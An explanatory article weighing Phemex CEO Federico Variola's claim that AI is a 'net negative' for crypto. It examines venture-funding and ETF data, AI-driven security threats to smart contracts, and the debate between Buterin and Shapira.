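# Is AI a "net negative" for crypto? The claim by Phemex CEO Federico Variola and the evidence

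## What Federico Variola said, and the terms needed to follow it

Crypto is the industry built around blockchains. It includes the coins, the networks that record them, the applications that run on those networks, and the companies that serve their users. The industry competes with artificial intelligence (AI) for investors' money. It also uses AI in its products and to defend against theft, while thieves use AI to steal crypto.

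On 16 September 2026 the trade publication Cointelegraph published remarks from its podcast *Chain Reaction* in which Federico Variola, chief executive of the crypto exchange Phemex, said that AI has been a "net negative" for crypto. The phrase covers four claims, about money, attackers, security costs and centralization, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Basic terms

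A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. They all follow the same rules for deciding which new transactions to add, so no single company can quietly rewrite the record. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best known blockchains. A coin or token exists only as an entry on such a ledger. Its owner spends it using a private key, a secret number that software uses to sign transactions. Other computers can check the signature without learning the key. Anyone who learns the key can spend the coins, and usually no bank can reverse the payment.

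People keep private keys in wallets, which may be programs or physical devices. A hot wallet stays connected to the internet so that it can send payments immediately. A cold wallet keeps its keys offline, which is slower but safer. In self-custody, the owner of the coins holds the keys. The main alternative is a centralized exchange, a company such as Phemex that runs a market in coins and holds its customers' coins and the keys to them. Customers don't have to protect a key themselves, but they have to trust the company to protect its keys.

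A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer one service, along with the team behind them. In a lending protocol, for example, a user locks up one coin as security and borrows another, and the contract sells the security automatically if its price falls too far. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, means financial services that protocols provide without a company holding the funds. A smart contract pays out to anyone who meets its conditions, including a thief who has found a condition the programmers overlooked. Some teams keep the power to pause their contracts, but nobody can stop a thief's withdrawal if the team has given up that power.

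Centralization is the concentration of custody, control or essential services in a few organizations. Bitcoin's inventor wanted people to be able to pay each other electronically without relying on a trusted company, so many people in crypto consider centralization a harm in itself, even when it makes users safer.

### The four claims

Variola called AI a "net negative" for crypto. He said that liquidity, meaning money ready to buy and trade assets, went to AI, that AI has empowered bad actors, that small teams now need a massive security budget, and that the fixes encourage centralization. These four claims are paraphrased, and only "net negative" is a direct quotation.

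The claim about liquidity is independent of the other three and could be true even if no hacker had ever used AI. The other three depend on one another. If AI makes it cheaper to find flaws in code and to deceive people, a team has to spend more to stay as safe as it was. Much of that spending is a fixed cost. If a code review costs 100,000 dollars, for example, that is a tenth of the funds in a protocol that holds one million dollars, but a ten-thousandth of the funds in one that holds a billion. Higher security costs therefore hurt small teams most, and those teams may close, hand the work to a few large providers, or never start. The argument fails if AI lowers the cost of defence as much as the cost of attack, because security spending then need not rise.

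Variola worried in particular about retail users, the ordinary people who use DeFi or look after their own keys. Unlike companies, they cannot hire a security team. He made an exception to his verdict for cases where AI agents help investors. AI agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

Variola had expressed this view before, on a December 2025 panel with Ian Rogers of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, and Dmytro Budorin of the security firm Hacken. Tomić (2025) reported the discussion in *If You Think Crypto Security Is a Tech Problem*. Asked whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, Variola answered that it "enhances attackers more than it makes people secure". As an example, he said people had used his likeness in video calls to try to defraud investors and business partners.

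On the same panel, Variola gave another explanation for the growth of crypto crime, one that does not involve AI. He said the year had been the worst yet because there was more value to steal, which attracts more thieves. Both causes can operate together, but blaming AI for a rise in thefts requires separating its effect from that of higher coin prices, which Variola's remarks on the panel did not attempt.

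### Variola's background and Phemex's plans for AI

Variola studied security before working in crypto, so he knows the subject, but he also runs a business with a stake in whether AI is a net negative for crypto. *Federico Variola Shares Tips as a Pioneer of the Web3 Revolution*, a sponsored profile on CoinDesk, says he earned a doctorate by studying how state actors can resist cyber intrusions. He told Oyebanji in *Beyond PoR* that he had studied international politics and become interested in game theory and cybersecurity. He was a founding member of Phemex, which opened in 2019 with four trading pairs, and has led it since 2021. The company reports more than 10 million users.

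On 19 February 2026, Phemex (2026) announced an "AI-Native Revolution" that would build AI into its management, operations and products. Variola called AI "a structural turning point for our industry". Six days later, the company launched a trading bot. Phemex (2026) said the bot automates several established strategies, including grid trading and the Martingale. Grid trading places buy and sell orders at set intervals around a price, and the Martingale in its classic form raises the stake after each loss. Variola said the launch proved that the AI strategy was operational.

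All of this is consistent with a gloomy view of the industry as a whole. An exchange can gain from a technology that shrinks the market if it takes enough share from its competitors. Suppose AI cuts the industry's revenue from 100 to 80, and one exchange uses AI to raise its share from 2 percent to 3 percent. Its revenue rises from 2 to 2.4. The exchange was right to adopt AI, since refusing would not have restored the industry's lost revenue, but its chief executive could still truthfully say that crypto would have been better off without AI.

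The two positions are partly in tension. Variola's published statement in February described only benefits for users, Phemex and the industry. It did not mention lost capital or stronger attackers, though he had warned about attackers two months earlier. Phemex also credits AI with protecting its customers. According to Phemex (2025), he said at the December 2025 event that the exchange now used AI to analyse user behaviour and stop threats early. He told Oyebanji that its new systems, which assess every login and withdrawal in real time, had automatically halted hundreds of suspicious withdrawals. Attackers may still have gained more than defenders, but by his own account defenders have gained something too, so the net effect depends on the size of the difference.

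His exception for helpful agents deserves some suspicion too, since Phemex sells them. Less than eleven weeks after the podcast remarks appeared, the company launched an AI Agent that researches markets, tests strategies against past prices and drafts orders. Phemex stressed in *Intelligence For You* (2026) that every order stays a draft until the user confirms it. That limit is real and consistent with Variola's earlier view on a BeInCrypto podcast, summarized in Cryptonewz's *Phemex CEO Federico Variola on AI, Prediction Markets, and the Next Phase*, that AI can help traders build strategies but human input remains essential. The launch also came with a prize draw worth 500,000 USDT, a token that tracks the dollar, and users could earn entries by running strategies in the new product. Exchanges earn fees when customers trade, whether or not those customers profit, and the announcement contained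 no figures on whether they do.

### The theft of January 2025

On 23 January 2025 thieves drained the hot wallets of Variola's own exchange, Phemex, on more than a dozen blockchains. Estimates of the loss rose over the following days. *Hack Track* (2025), by the blockchain analytics company Merkle Science, lists early figures of 29 million dollars from the security firm Cyvers, 37 million from a news outlet and 69 million from PeckShield, another security firm. Merkle Science suggested that the figures differed because the theft was still going on when the first alerts went out, and because some observers may have counted Phemex's own emergency transfers to safe wallets as stolen money. Halborn, a security firm, later put the total at about 73 million, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Drain Over $85 Million From Crypto Exchange Phemex* gave the highest figure. Merkle Science estimated that a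 loss of about 70 million dollars was roughly 15 percent of the exchange's funds.

Researchers cited by SecurityWeek found that a breach of access controls had given the attackers control of the hot wallets. Halborn thought compromised private keys were the likely cause, and DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto data, also classifies the theft as a private key compromise. In October 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that tracks violations of UN sanctions on North Korea, attributed the theft to North Korean state hackers. It cited information from one member state but did not present the evidence.

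None of these accounts ties the theft to AI. On the December panel, Variola drew a lesson from it about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain access. He said attackers start with interns and designers and work their way up to people with more authority. AI can write such messages, but he did not say it had done so in this case, and the theft is not evidence for his claim about AI and attackers.

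To recover, Phemex rebuilt its monitoring and adopted Shamir secret sharing, a method that splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can restore it and any smaller number reveals nothing. It also moved sensitive operations into Nitro Enclaves, sealed-off compartments on Amazon's cloud servers. An exchange with millions of customers can pay for this, but a team of five would find it harder, which is the point Variola made about small teams. Part of the remedy also relies on one very large company, a small instance of the centralization he complained of. Variola told Oyebanji that users had lost no funds. If so, the company bore the loss, which customers of a protocol often cannot count on.

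### Where his interest lies

A centralized exchange gains when people give up self-custody, because it can earn fees on the coins they move there. Variola's worry about retail users who hold their own keys is therefore also an argument for becoming his customer. But he treats centralization as a drawback, which suggests he wasn't only promoting exchanges, since he could have presented the drift toward them as good news.

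He has come close to doing so before. In Phemex's *Meet the Exchange CEO Who Thinks There Are Too Many Tokens*, a sponsored article that ran on CoinDesk in July 2025, he called centralized exchanges "kind of underrated", and the writer paraphrased him as saying that centralization means security. He was referring to how many complex products the exchanges offer when he said "underrated", so the remark is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks. The article also quotes him as wanting some projects to keep "centralization" as a key tenet. BeInCrypto's *How Centralized Exchanges Are Adapting to the On-Chain Economy*, which appears to draw on the same interview, instead quotes him as saying "decentralization", for which he praises Bitcoin and Ethereum. BeInCrypto's version makes more sense, so the sponsored article probably has the wrong word.

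Phemex has an interest in both centralized and decentralized trading. In December 2025 Variola announced plans to combine its centralized exchange with a decentralized one, where people trade through smart contracts, and with a self-custodial wallet. Cointelegraph, which later published the "net negative" remarks, co-hosted the event where he announced the plans. This business tie is relevant to judging the remarks, but it does not make them false.

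### What "net negative" could mean

Calling AI a net negative for crypto means comparing crypto as it is with crypto as it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the version without AI, so every answer rests on an estimate. The comparison also requires choosing what to measure, and Variola's four claims involve several possible measures.

One is the price of coins, and another is funding for new companies and protocols. Funding can fall while prices rise, because someone who buys bitcoin from another holder isn't financing a start-up. According to Variola's account in the CoinDesk profile, Phemex funded itself from the start and turned down venture capital. A shortage of venture capital would hurt young competitors more than Phemex, while a fall in prices and trading would hurt them all.

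Users' safety is a third candidate, and the result depends on how it is measured. If thefts double from $1 billion to $2 billion while the value of all coins triples, more money is stolen, but each dollar in crypto is a third less likely to be stolen. Variola's remark about the growing prize is a reason to look at both the total stolen and the share stolen.

Decentralization and safety can move in opposite directions. A beginner who gives up a badly protected wallet for an account at a careful exchange may well be safer, but the move makes the industry slightly more centralized and the exchange a more valuable target. In December 2025 Variola thought users were moving toward self-custody instead, and he welcomed it. Tomić quoted him as saying that as self-custody spread, hackers would "have to target individuals one by one". That protects people only as long as individual attacks take a lot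 of work, and software that can write a plausible message to each of a million wallet owners reduces that work.

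## The two opposing views of what AI does to crypto

Variola and others argued in September 2026 about what AI would do to crypto. The best-known optimist, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, expects AI to eventually make software safer. Buterin was responding to other people, not Variola, and the two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### The negative view

Variola gave his conclusions without spelling out the premises. His argument about money assumes that investors have a limited amount for risky bets in any one year, and that AI currently offers them a more persuasive case than crypto does, with paying customers and fast growth. If so, some of the money that goes to AI would otherwise have gone to crypto. How much is unclear, since a fund that buys into an AI company might otherwise have chosen biotechnology. The amount available for risky bets may not be fixed either,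 because people who get rich on AI can put part of their gains into crypto.

The argument about attackers starts from how exposed smart contracts are. They hold money, their payments are final, and anyone can read their code on the blockchain, though sometimes only in the low-level form that the network's computers run. A thief who finds the right flaw in a lending protocol can have the coins within seconds, whereas a criminal who steals a hospital's records still has to sell them or extort the hospital. Cheaper bug-finding should therefore hurt crypto more than most other software.

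If AI makes it cheaper to search contracts for flaws, thieves would have reason to target smaller protocols. Suppose that a search costs C dollars and succeeds with probability p, and that a successful thief takes everything in the contract, V dollars. Ignoring the risk of prison, the search is worthwhile when p × V is greater than C, or when V is greater than C/p. If a search costs 50,000 dollars and succeeds one time in twenty, only contracts holding more than 1 million dollars are worth searching. If AI cuts the cost to 5,000 dollars, the threshold drops to 100,000 dollars, and many more protocols become worth robbing even though the thief's chance of success hasn't changed.

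zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic code, has described a similar change for zero-knowledge proofs, a technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Few attackers understood such code, and simpler contracts elsewhere often held more money. Those systems therefore had what the firm called "a kind of accidental shelter", which it thinks they are quickly losing.

In The Block's *It's an unfair game* (2026), Ronghui Gu, chief executive of the security company CertiK, said that attackers can concentrate their computing power on a single protocol, while a security firm has to divide its own among dozens of clients. This describes a security firm's problem well, but it applies less clearly to a protocol that runs its own searches, because it has only its own code to defend.

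The remaining steps lead to centralization. Small protocols that thieves used to ignore now face the fixed costs of security too, so some close or never launch. Users then move their coins to a large company that can afford a security department and perhaps cover a loss.

That last step is the weakest. Users do flee after thefts. Two hacks in April 2026 set off an investor exodus from one major platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). But people who leave a protocol may switch to an older one, move to a hardware wallet, or sell their coins. Variola had seen users moving the other way, toward self-custody.

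### Shapira's forecast

Liron Shapira, an angel investor who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, takes the pessimistic view. On 6 September 2026 he wrote on X that he had 50 percent confidence that bitcoin's price would fall by 50 percent or more within two years. He said the cause would be AI undermining "what people imagined were its security or robustness guarantees" (quoted in Crowdfund Insider, 2026).

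Shapira forecast a 50 percent chance that AI would trigger a 50 percent fall in Bitcoin, but some reports omitted the probability. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Could Crash Bitcoin by 50%* presented him as claiming that AI will trigger the crash.

Bitcoin traded near 80,000 dollars at the time, so the forecast concerns a price below about 40,000 dollars by September 2028. Such a price would not show that Shapira was right about the cause, because Bitcoin also lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022 for reasons other than AI. If the price holds up, that will be only modest evidence against a forecast made at even odds.

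Shapira also didn't say which part of bitcoin's security would fail, as BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Crash durch KI?* pointed out. It might be the cryptography, the programs that run the network, or the wallets and exchanges around it. His wording doesn't require a successful attack. The price can fall without any coins being stolen if enough holders come to doubt guarantees they had taken for granted.

Variola claims that AI has already harmed the industry, whereas Shapira's claim is about a future price. A person could consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

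### The positive view

Buterin replied to Shapira on 7 September that he took the opposite side. He was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and saw the transition as the main problem. He called the chance of a break in bitcoin's hash functions or proof of work "tiny". A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse, and proof of work is the computing contest that decides who adds the next block. Buterin expected bitcoin to handle at least the problems that people can fix without social consensus, meaning broad agreement among users to change the rules. He gave the example of updating the network's software against attacks on its communications.

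Later that month, Buterin disputed the broader idea that AI hacking dooms cybersecurity. He wrote that security is "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together", in a post quoted in CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. This view rests on several premises, and Buterin is not the only source for them.

The most basic argument is that a program's owner can use the same AI tools as thieves to find flaws, and can do so before releasing the program. According to *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, a defender who finds and patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever. On this view, a program has a limited number of flaws, and defenders can remove them all. Suppose a contract has ten flaws, each run of an AI model has an even chance of finding each remaining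 flaw, and the owner fixes every flaw found. If the runs are independent, the chance that any flaw survives ten runs is about 1 percent, so a thief who then uses the same model will almost certainly find nothing.

The runs may not be independent, though. A flaw that today's model cannot recognize will go undetected no matter how many times it runs, and next year's model may find it in minutes. This is a particular problem for crypto because some smart contracts cannot be changed after release, so they stay exposed to every later model. A team that can repair its contract usually also has some power over the funds, and users have to trust it. The lasting repairs that help defenders elsewhere can therefore make a protocol less decentralized.

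Buterin's answer is to rely less on searching for flaws and more on formal verification, which means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. If the proof covers the whole program and the specification is right, a thief can't break the proven property, even with a better AI model. Buterin argued that AI able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and results about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can also prove that even a very complicated program is secure. This is plausible as far as mathematical difficulty goes, but a flawed program has to be repaired before anyone can prove it secure, and people still have to decide what "secure" means.

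Gu is gloomier than Buterin about the present but agrees with him here. He told The Block that if an AI model searches code for 30 hours and finds no bugs, that doesn't prove there are none, and that formal verification is the only known way to prove it.

The cost of security bears most directly on Variola's argument. Proofs used to take more work than the programs themselves, and audits depended on scarce and expensive specialists. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin apuesta el 90% de su fortuna* (2026) reports Buterin's argument that attack used to be cheaper than defence, but automation changes this by making continuous auditing cheap. If the fixed cost of security falls far enough, small teams gain more than large ones, and the pressure toward centralization eases. However, the article also concludes that the outcome will depend on how many resources each organization devotes to protecting itself,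 which puts small teams at a disadvantage.

Defenders also need access to good models. In August 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute and more than 40 crypto organizations, including Coinbase, asked leading AI laboratories to give vetted open-source security teams controlled access to especially powerful models, according to wallstreet:online's *Droht Bitcoin wegen KI ein 50-%-Crash?* The request suggests that defenders can't assume their tools will match those of attackers. Such access would help them, but it would also make the security of an open industry depend on decisions by a few AI companies.

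### The limits Buterin sets on his own case

In *Vitalik*, a translated essay from May, Buterin (2026) predicted that AI would by default produce a lot of careless code and more bugs. He expects software to divide into a secure core and a less reliable edge, which would run with as few permissions as possible. Developers would keep the core small and use AI to verify it far more strictly than today. Ethereum and parts of operating systems would be among these cores.

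This works best where a program's goal is much simpler than its code. A cryptographic system can have thousands of lines of code but a security goal that fits in one sentence. This is harder to do for a wallet's screen, because a full description of what it should show may be as long as the program. According to the Turkish report *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, Buterin made this point about user interfaces in his September post. Retail users, the people Variola worries about most, use crypto mainly through those interfaces.

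He also warned that a definition of security can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. A team that verifies only the parts it considers critical may lose everything through a flaw in another part, so he wants proofs to cover whole programs. He told one respondent on X that the industry would have to extend the approach to operating systems and hardware, which he called "the hard thing". A five-person lending protocol can't do that work by itself and would have to build on components that others had already verified.

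In the May essay, Buterin also wrote that if defenders could not regain the advantage, internet security would have to come from economies of scale and from hunting down attackers around the world. He presents trust in verified code as the alternative to trust in a few powerful organizations. Variola has a similar fear about centralization, but he thinks it has begun, while Buterin treats it as the result of defenders failing.

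By October Buterin had become more cautious about cryptography itself. The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) reported his warning that AI-accelerated mathematics could break ECDSA sooner than expected. Owners of ether and most owners of bitcoin authorize payments with ECDSA signatures, and anyone who broke the method could work out private keys from public ones. Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake thought this could happen within months in the worst case. Buterin also saw a good chance that lattice-based methods, a leading candidate to replace ECDSA, "will take serious hits from the next two years of AI math". He preferred hash-based methods where possible. But he told holders not to rush their coins to new addresses, because he had lost more to botched moves than to hacks.

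This evidence is consistent with Buterin's September statement, which called the chance of a break "tiny" only for hash functions and proof of work, but it exposes a gap. Replacing bitcoin's signature method would require users to agree on new rules and then move their coins, and Buterin had limited his confidence to problems that don't need social consensus. The evidence also complicates his argument about security proofs. A proof that a payment system is secure usually assumes that nobody can break the cryptography the system uses. Progress in AI mathematics makes such proofs easier to write, but it may also undermine their assumptions.

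### Other arguments on the positive side

Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, has said that AI can be one of crypto's biggest defences. This is compatible with Variola's view that attackers gain more from AI, because AI could be among the best defences available and still help attackers more than defenders.

Another argument, unrelated to security, is that AI agents will need crypto to pay each other for data, computing time and other services. A program cannot open a bank account in its own name, but it can use a private key. Blockchains also work at all hours and across borders, and some can carry payments too small for a card network to handle cheaply. If agents become common and pay this way, AI's growth will bring crypto new customers and offset some of the money AI has drawn away from it.

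AI agents may not need crypto to make payments, because the company that runs an agent already has a bank account and can give the agent a card or a prepaid balance. Even if agents do use crypto, they might pay mostly in tokens that track the dollar. That would be good for the companies that issue those tokens but might do little for bitcoin's price or for a small lending protocol looking for investors.

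### What the speakers have at stake

Buterin told Shapira that he was "basically taking this bet" with about 90 percent of his net worth. Before the argument, in May 2026, he had said that nearly 90 percent of his wealth was in ether, Ethereum's coin, and that he had already committed the rest to open-source projects, according to Crowdfund Insider.

His holdings are evidence that he means what he says, but they are a poor measure of his confidence. He never gave a probability for the crash, and someone who put it at 40 percent could also disagree with Shapira's forecast. He holds ether, not bitcoin, and he acquired his fortune in it by helping to create Ethereum, not by weighing the risks of AI in 2026. Ether can also rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Owning it gives him a motive to reassure other holders.

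Shapira's interests are different. Tangermann wrote in *One of Coinbase's First Investors Says Crypto Is Worthless* that Shapira turned a $10,000 investment in the exchange Coinbase into about $6 million and then called crypto "essentially worthless". He invested in 2012 and sold in 2021, according to Futurism. Because he has already taken his profit, a crash would cost him little on that investment, and it would support both his opinion of crypto and the theme of his podcast. He was also hostile to crypto before he made his forecast about AI, so it is unclear how much of his pessimism comes from AI.

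CertiK sells security services to crypto companies, so it can gain customers both from Gu's claim that attackers are ahead and from Newson's claim that AI can be used for defense. Variola runs an exchange that may gain from users' fears about self-custody. All three know the industry well, but their financial interests are a reason to look for independent evidence.

### Where they disagree

The two views appear to conflict largely because Variola describes the record so far, while Buterin describes what developers can achieve if they change how they work. Variola also describes an industry structured so that small teams and individuals have to protect themselves. Buterin's claim is conditional, as the word "once" in his September post shows. Suppose thefts double for three years and then fall to a tenth of their old level as verified code spreads. Variola would have been right about those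 three years and Buterin about the years after, but a small protocol that closed in the second year would not benefit from the recovery.

They are also partly talking about different things. Buterin's argument is about software and doesn't deal with where investors put their money. A proof about a program also doesn't protect someone who is tricked by a fake video call into sending coins to a thief. Buterin acknowledges part of this gap by listing leaked keys among the risks that the word "secure" can hide.

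Four disagreements remain that evidence could help to settle:

1. Has AI taken money that would otherwise have gone to crypto, and has it brought in enough new business to make up for it? Funding figures alone can't answer this. It matters whether the same investors moved from one industry to the other, and whether crypto funding fell for reasons of its own.

2. Have attacks on crypto become worse because of AI? The amount stolen would have to grow faster than the amount there is to steal, and investigators would have to find AI at work in the thefts that account for the growth.

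3. Do defenders gain as much from AI as attackers? One test is who finds more of the serious flaws first when both have similar models and budgets. Another is how often thieves get around verified code by stealing keys or deceiving people.

4. Do security costs push crypto toward centralization? If Variola is right, small teams should be closing or handing over their security to a few providers, and large custodians should hold a growing share of coins. If AI makes good security cheap, both trends should weaken.

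## Whether AI has drawn money away from crypto

People who say that AI has diverted money from crypto could mean that crypto received less than before, that it received a smaller share of a growing total, or that it received less than it would have without AI. Only the last would make AI a net negative for crypto.

Suppose crypto companies raise 5 billion dollars a year out of the 100 billion that all startups raise. If AI adds another 50 billion to the total and crypto still raises 5 billion, crypto's share falls from 5 to 3.3 percent, but it has lost nothing if it would have raised 5 billion anyway. If it would have raised 8 billion without AI, it has lost 3 billion, even though the amount it raised did not fall.

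### Venture capital

Venture capital is money that specialized funds invest in young private companies in exchange for part ownership. Galaxy, a company that trades, lends and invests in crypto, reports each quarter how much venture capital crypto companies raise. Its total for 2025 was 20 billion dollars in 1,660 deals, the most since 2022, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto VC Explodes in Q4 2025*. Crypto companies raised 8.5 billion of that in the last quarter.

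The pace then dropped to roughly 4 billion dollars in 355 deals in the first quarter of 2026, according to Galaxy (2026). HedgeCo.Net's *Crypto Venture Investment Fell 20% to $4.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2026), citing Galaxy's research, reported 4.52 billion in 296 deals in the third quarter. That was down 20 percent from the previous quarter, so the second-quarter total was about 5.7 billion.

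Comparing the third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes the effect of the unusually large fourth quarter. Omelchenko's *Seven Deals Made up 50% of Q3 Crypto VC Activity* gives Galaxy's figure for the third quarter of 2025 as 4.65 billion dollars, while Galaxy's own summary gives 4.59 billion. On either figure, crypto companies raised almost the same amount in both quarters. Over the same period, venture investment in all industries rose from 104 to 159 billion dollars, according to data from the research company Crunchbase in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), so crypto's share fell from about 4.5 percent to 2.8 percent.

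Crypto venture investment rose by roughly a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, to 14.5 billion dollars by Galaxy's count. The figure for the same months of 2025 was about 11.5 billion, calculated by subtracting the fourth quarter from the 2025 total. Crypto's share of venture investment still fell, because global venture investment doubled to 698 billion dollars, according to figures from another research company, CB Insights, that the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

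| Period | Crypto venture (Galaxy) | All venture | Crypto's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $4.65 billion | $104 billion (Crunchbase) | 4.5% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $4.52 billion | $159 billion (Crunchbase) | 2.8% |
| January–September 2025 | about $11.5 billion | about $350 billion (CB Insights) | 3.3% |
| January–September 2026 | $14.5 billion | $698 billion (CB Insights) | 2.1% |

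These shares are rough because each divides one company's count by another's. Galaxy uses its own definition of a crypto company, and its 2025 total includes a 3 billion dollar investment in Revolut, which is mainly a banking app. The global totals also differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted 159 billion dollars, while CB Insights counted 187 billion, including money for Liverpool Football Club. The accounting firm KPMG counted 170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Crunchbase also revises its figures as it learns of more deals. BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025) reported its initial count for the third quarter of 2025 as 97 billion. But Crunchbase and CB Insights both found that the total grew by about 53 percent in a year, so crypto's share fell by more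 than a third on either count.

Nearly all of that growth went to AI. AI companies received about 46 percent of venture money in the third quarter of 2025, according to Crunchbase, and almost two thirds a year later, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Companies outside AI raised around 55 billion dollars in each quarter, and crypto funding was equal to about 8 percent of that amount both times. So crypto kept pace with other industries outside AI, although some companies count as both crypto and AI.

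CB Insights found a smaller AI share for the quarter, $103 billion of $187 billion, but a larger one for the nine months, $496 billion of $698 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI laboratories, together raised about $227 billion, nearly a third of all venture investment worldwide.

How much crypto lost depends on what those investors would have done otherwise. If crypto had kept its 4.5 percent share, it would have raised about 7.1 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, or 2.6 billion more than it did. But that assumes investors would have invested the extra 55 billion dollars without AI and spread it across industries as before. If the new money came only because of AI, crypto lost none of it. The loss for that quarter was probably between zero and 2.6 billion dollars, and the range cannot be narrowed using the venture totals.

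### Fewer and larger deals

The total was stable, but less of it went to younger companies, which matters more for Variola's argument about small teams. Later-stage companies received 76 percent of the crypto money in the third quarter of 2026, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Funding for younger companies, which are the least able to pay for security, therefore fell by almost half, from about 2 billion dollars to 1.1 billion.

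Other counts also show that the money is concentrated. The advisory firm Architect Partners found $4.4 billion in 224 rounds, its lowest quarterly number since at least 2023, according to The Ritz Herald's *Crypto’s Recovery Faces a New Test in Funding and Compliance* (2026). The ten largest rounds took 58 percent of that total. In May, crypto companies closed only about 50 deals, but a billion-dollar investment in Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, kept the dollar total high, as CVJ.CH reported in *Krypto-VC-Deals fallen auf tiefsten Stand seit 2020* (2026).

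Deal counts have also fallen outside crypto, though. Galaxy's figures show that the number of crypto deals fell about 16 percent in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. CB Insights found an 18 percent fall across all industries and a 21 percent fall in AI. Investors have been making fewer and larger investments everywhere, including in AI, so a small crypto team might have had trouble raising money even if its investors had no interest in AI.

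### Other reasons for weak crypto funding

Venture funds raise money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments before investing it. For crypto funds, raising money has been harder than investing it. Only three new crypto venture funds finished raising money in the third quarter of 2026, the fewest since 2019, and they raised $1.3 billion in total. But at the pace of the first nine months, crypto funds would raise about $8.2 billion in 2026, slightly less than the $8.75 billion of 2025. Established managers can still raise large funds, but new ones struggle.

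Galaxy named AI as one of several causes. In its first-quarter report, it first blamed the wider economy and the crypto failures of 2022 and 2023, then wrote that AI had "commanded some attention previously paid in crypto investing". In the third quarter, it added upcoming share offerings by AI labs, rising interest rates and the delay of the CLARITY Act, a US bill that would set rules for crypto markets. It did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

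Interest rates matter because venture investors wait many years for a return. The promise of 100 dollars in ten years is worth about 68 dollars today at a rate of 4 percent, but only about 61 at 5 percent. A rise in rates therefore makes a young company less attractive even if its prospects haven't changed. The legal delay affects crypto more than other industries, because investors don't know which businesses will be legal or what it will cost to comply.

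Galaxy also blamed competition from exchange-traded funds and treasury companies. A bitcoin exchange-traded fund, or ETF, holds bitcoin and sells its shares on a stock exchange. Treasury companies are listed companies that raise money mainly to buy and hold coins. An endowment that buys an ETF instead of backing a crypto venture fund has moved its money within crypto. That shift takes money from start-ups but not from the industry as a whole, and it has nothing to do with AI.

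Some of the trouble comes from crypto's own record. As coin prices fell, Bloomberg's *Crypto Crashes Rattle Venture Capitalists After $19 Billion Haul* (2026) described an industry that boomed on speculation and has struggled to build businesses with lasting revenue. Fear of theft may keep other investors away. A fund manager with a poor record in crypto would have trouble raising money in any year, though AI gives the manager's investors an appealing alternative.

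### Coins, exchange-traded funds and small investors

Variola's claim was about liquidity, which is broader than venture capital and includes the trading money that exchanges like Phemex depend on for fees.

Crypto prices rose while trading fell in the quarter when Variola made his remarks. The total value of all coins rose 39.6 percent to nearly 3 trillion dollars, according to figures from the data company CoinGecko that The Ritz Herald reported. Average daily trading fell 8.6 percent, and trading of coins on the ten largest centralized exchanges fell 14.2 percent to 1.65 trillion dollars. An exchange's chief executive could see his business shrink while his customers' coins gained value. A few purchases at a higher price raise the value of every coin in existence, so the gain of roughly 840 billion dollars doesn't mean that a similar amount of new money arrived. Some new money did arrive,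 since US bitcoin ETFs took in about 6.2 billion dollars more than they paid out that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Bitcoin ETFs Post $6.2 Billion in Third-Quarter Net Inflows* (2026).

Over a longer period the ETF figures support Variola better, because they show a clear fall in the money reaching crypto through one important channel. The funds took in 35.2 billion dollars in 2024 and 21.4 billion in 2025, according to CVJ.CH's *Bitcoin-ETFs verbuchen im Rekordabflüsse von 5.5 Mrd. USD* (2026). Their total since opening was 57.2 billion in October 2026, so the first ten months of the year had added less than a billion. By late November the total had fallen to about 51.2 billion.

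Bitcoin reached a record of more than 126,000 dollars in October 2025, then crashed when President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. By the end of March 2026, the crypto market's total value was about 45 percent below its October peak, according to CoinGecko. AI didn't set off the crash, but it may explain why money was slow to return.

Some investors have moved money from crypto to AI. Mint's *Meet the crypto bros who pivoted to AI*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes Daniel Koss, a 30-year-old in Switzerland who sold a six-figure holding of bitcoin and put everything into AI. Ryan Ho, who runs a trading app, moved much of a seven-figure bitcoin position into chip makers and other AI shares. Ho said crypto traders had begun trading AI shares partly because platforms they already used for crypto, such as Hyperliquid, started to offer contracts on them. When they do this, money leaves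 coins, but a crypto platform still earns the fees. Another trader in the story sold coins to buy a Ferrari and Pokémon cards. These cases don't show how many investors have moved from crypto to AI.

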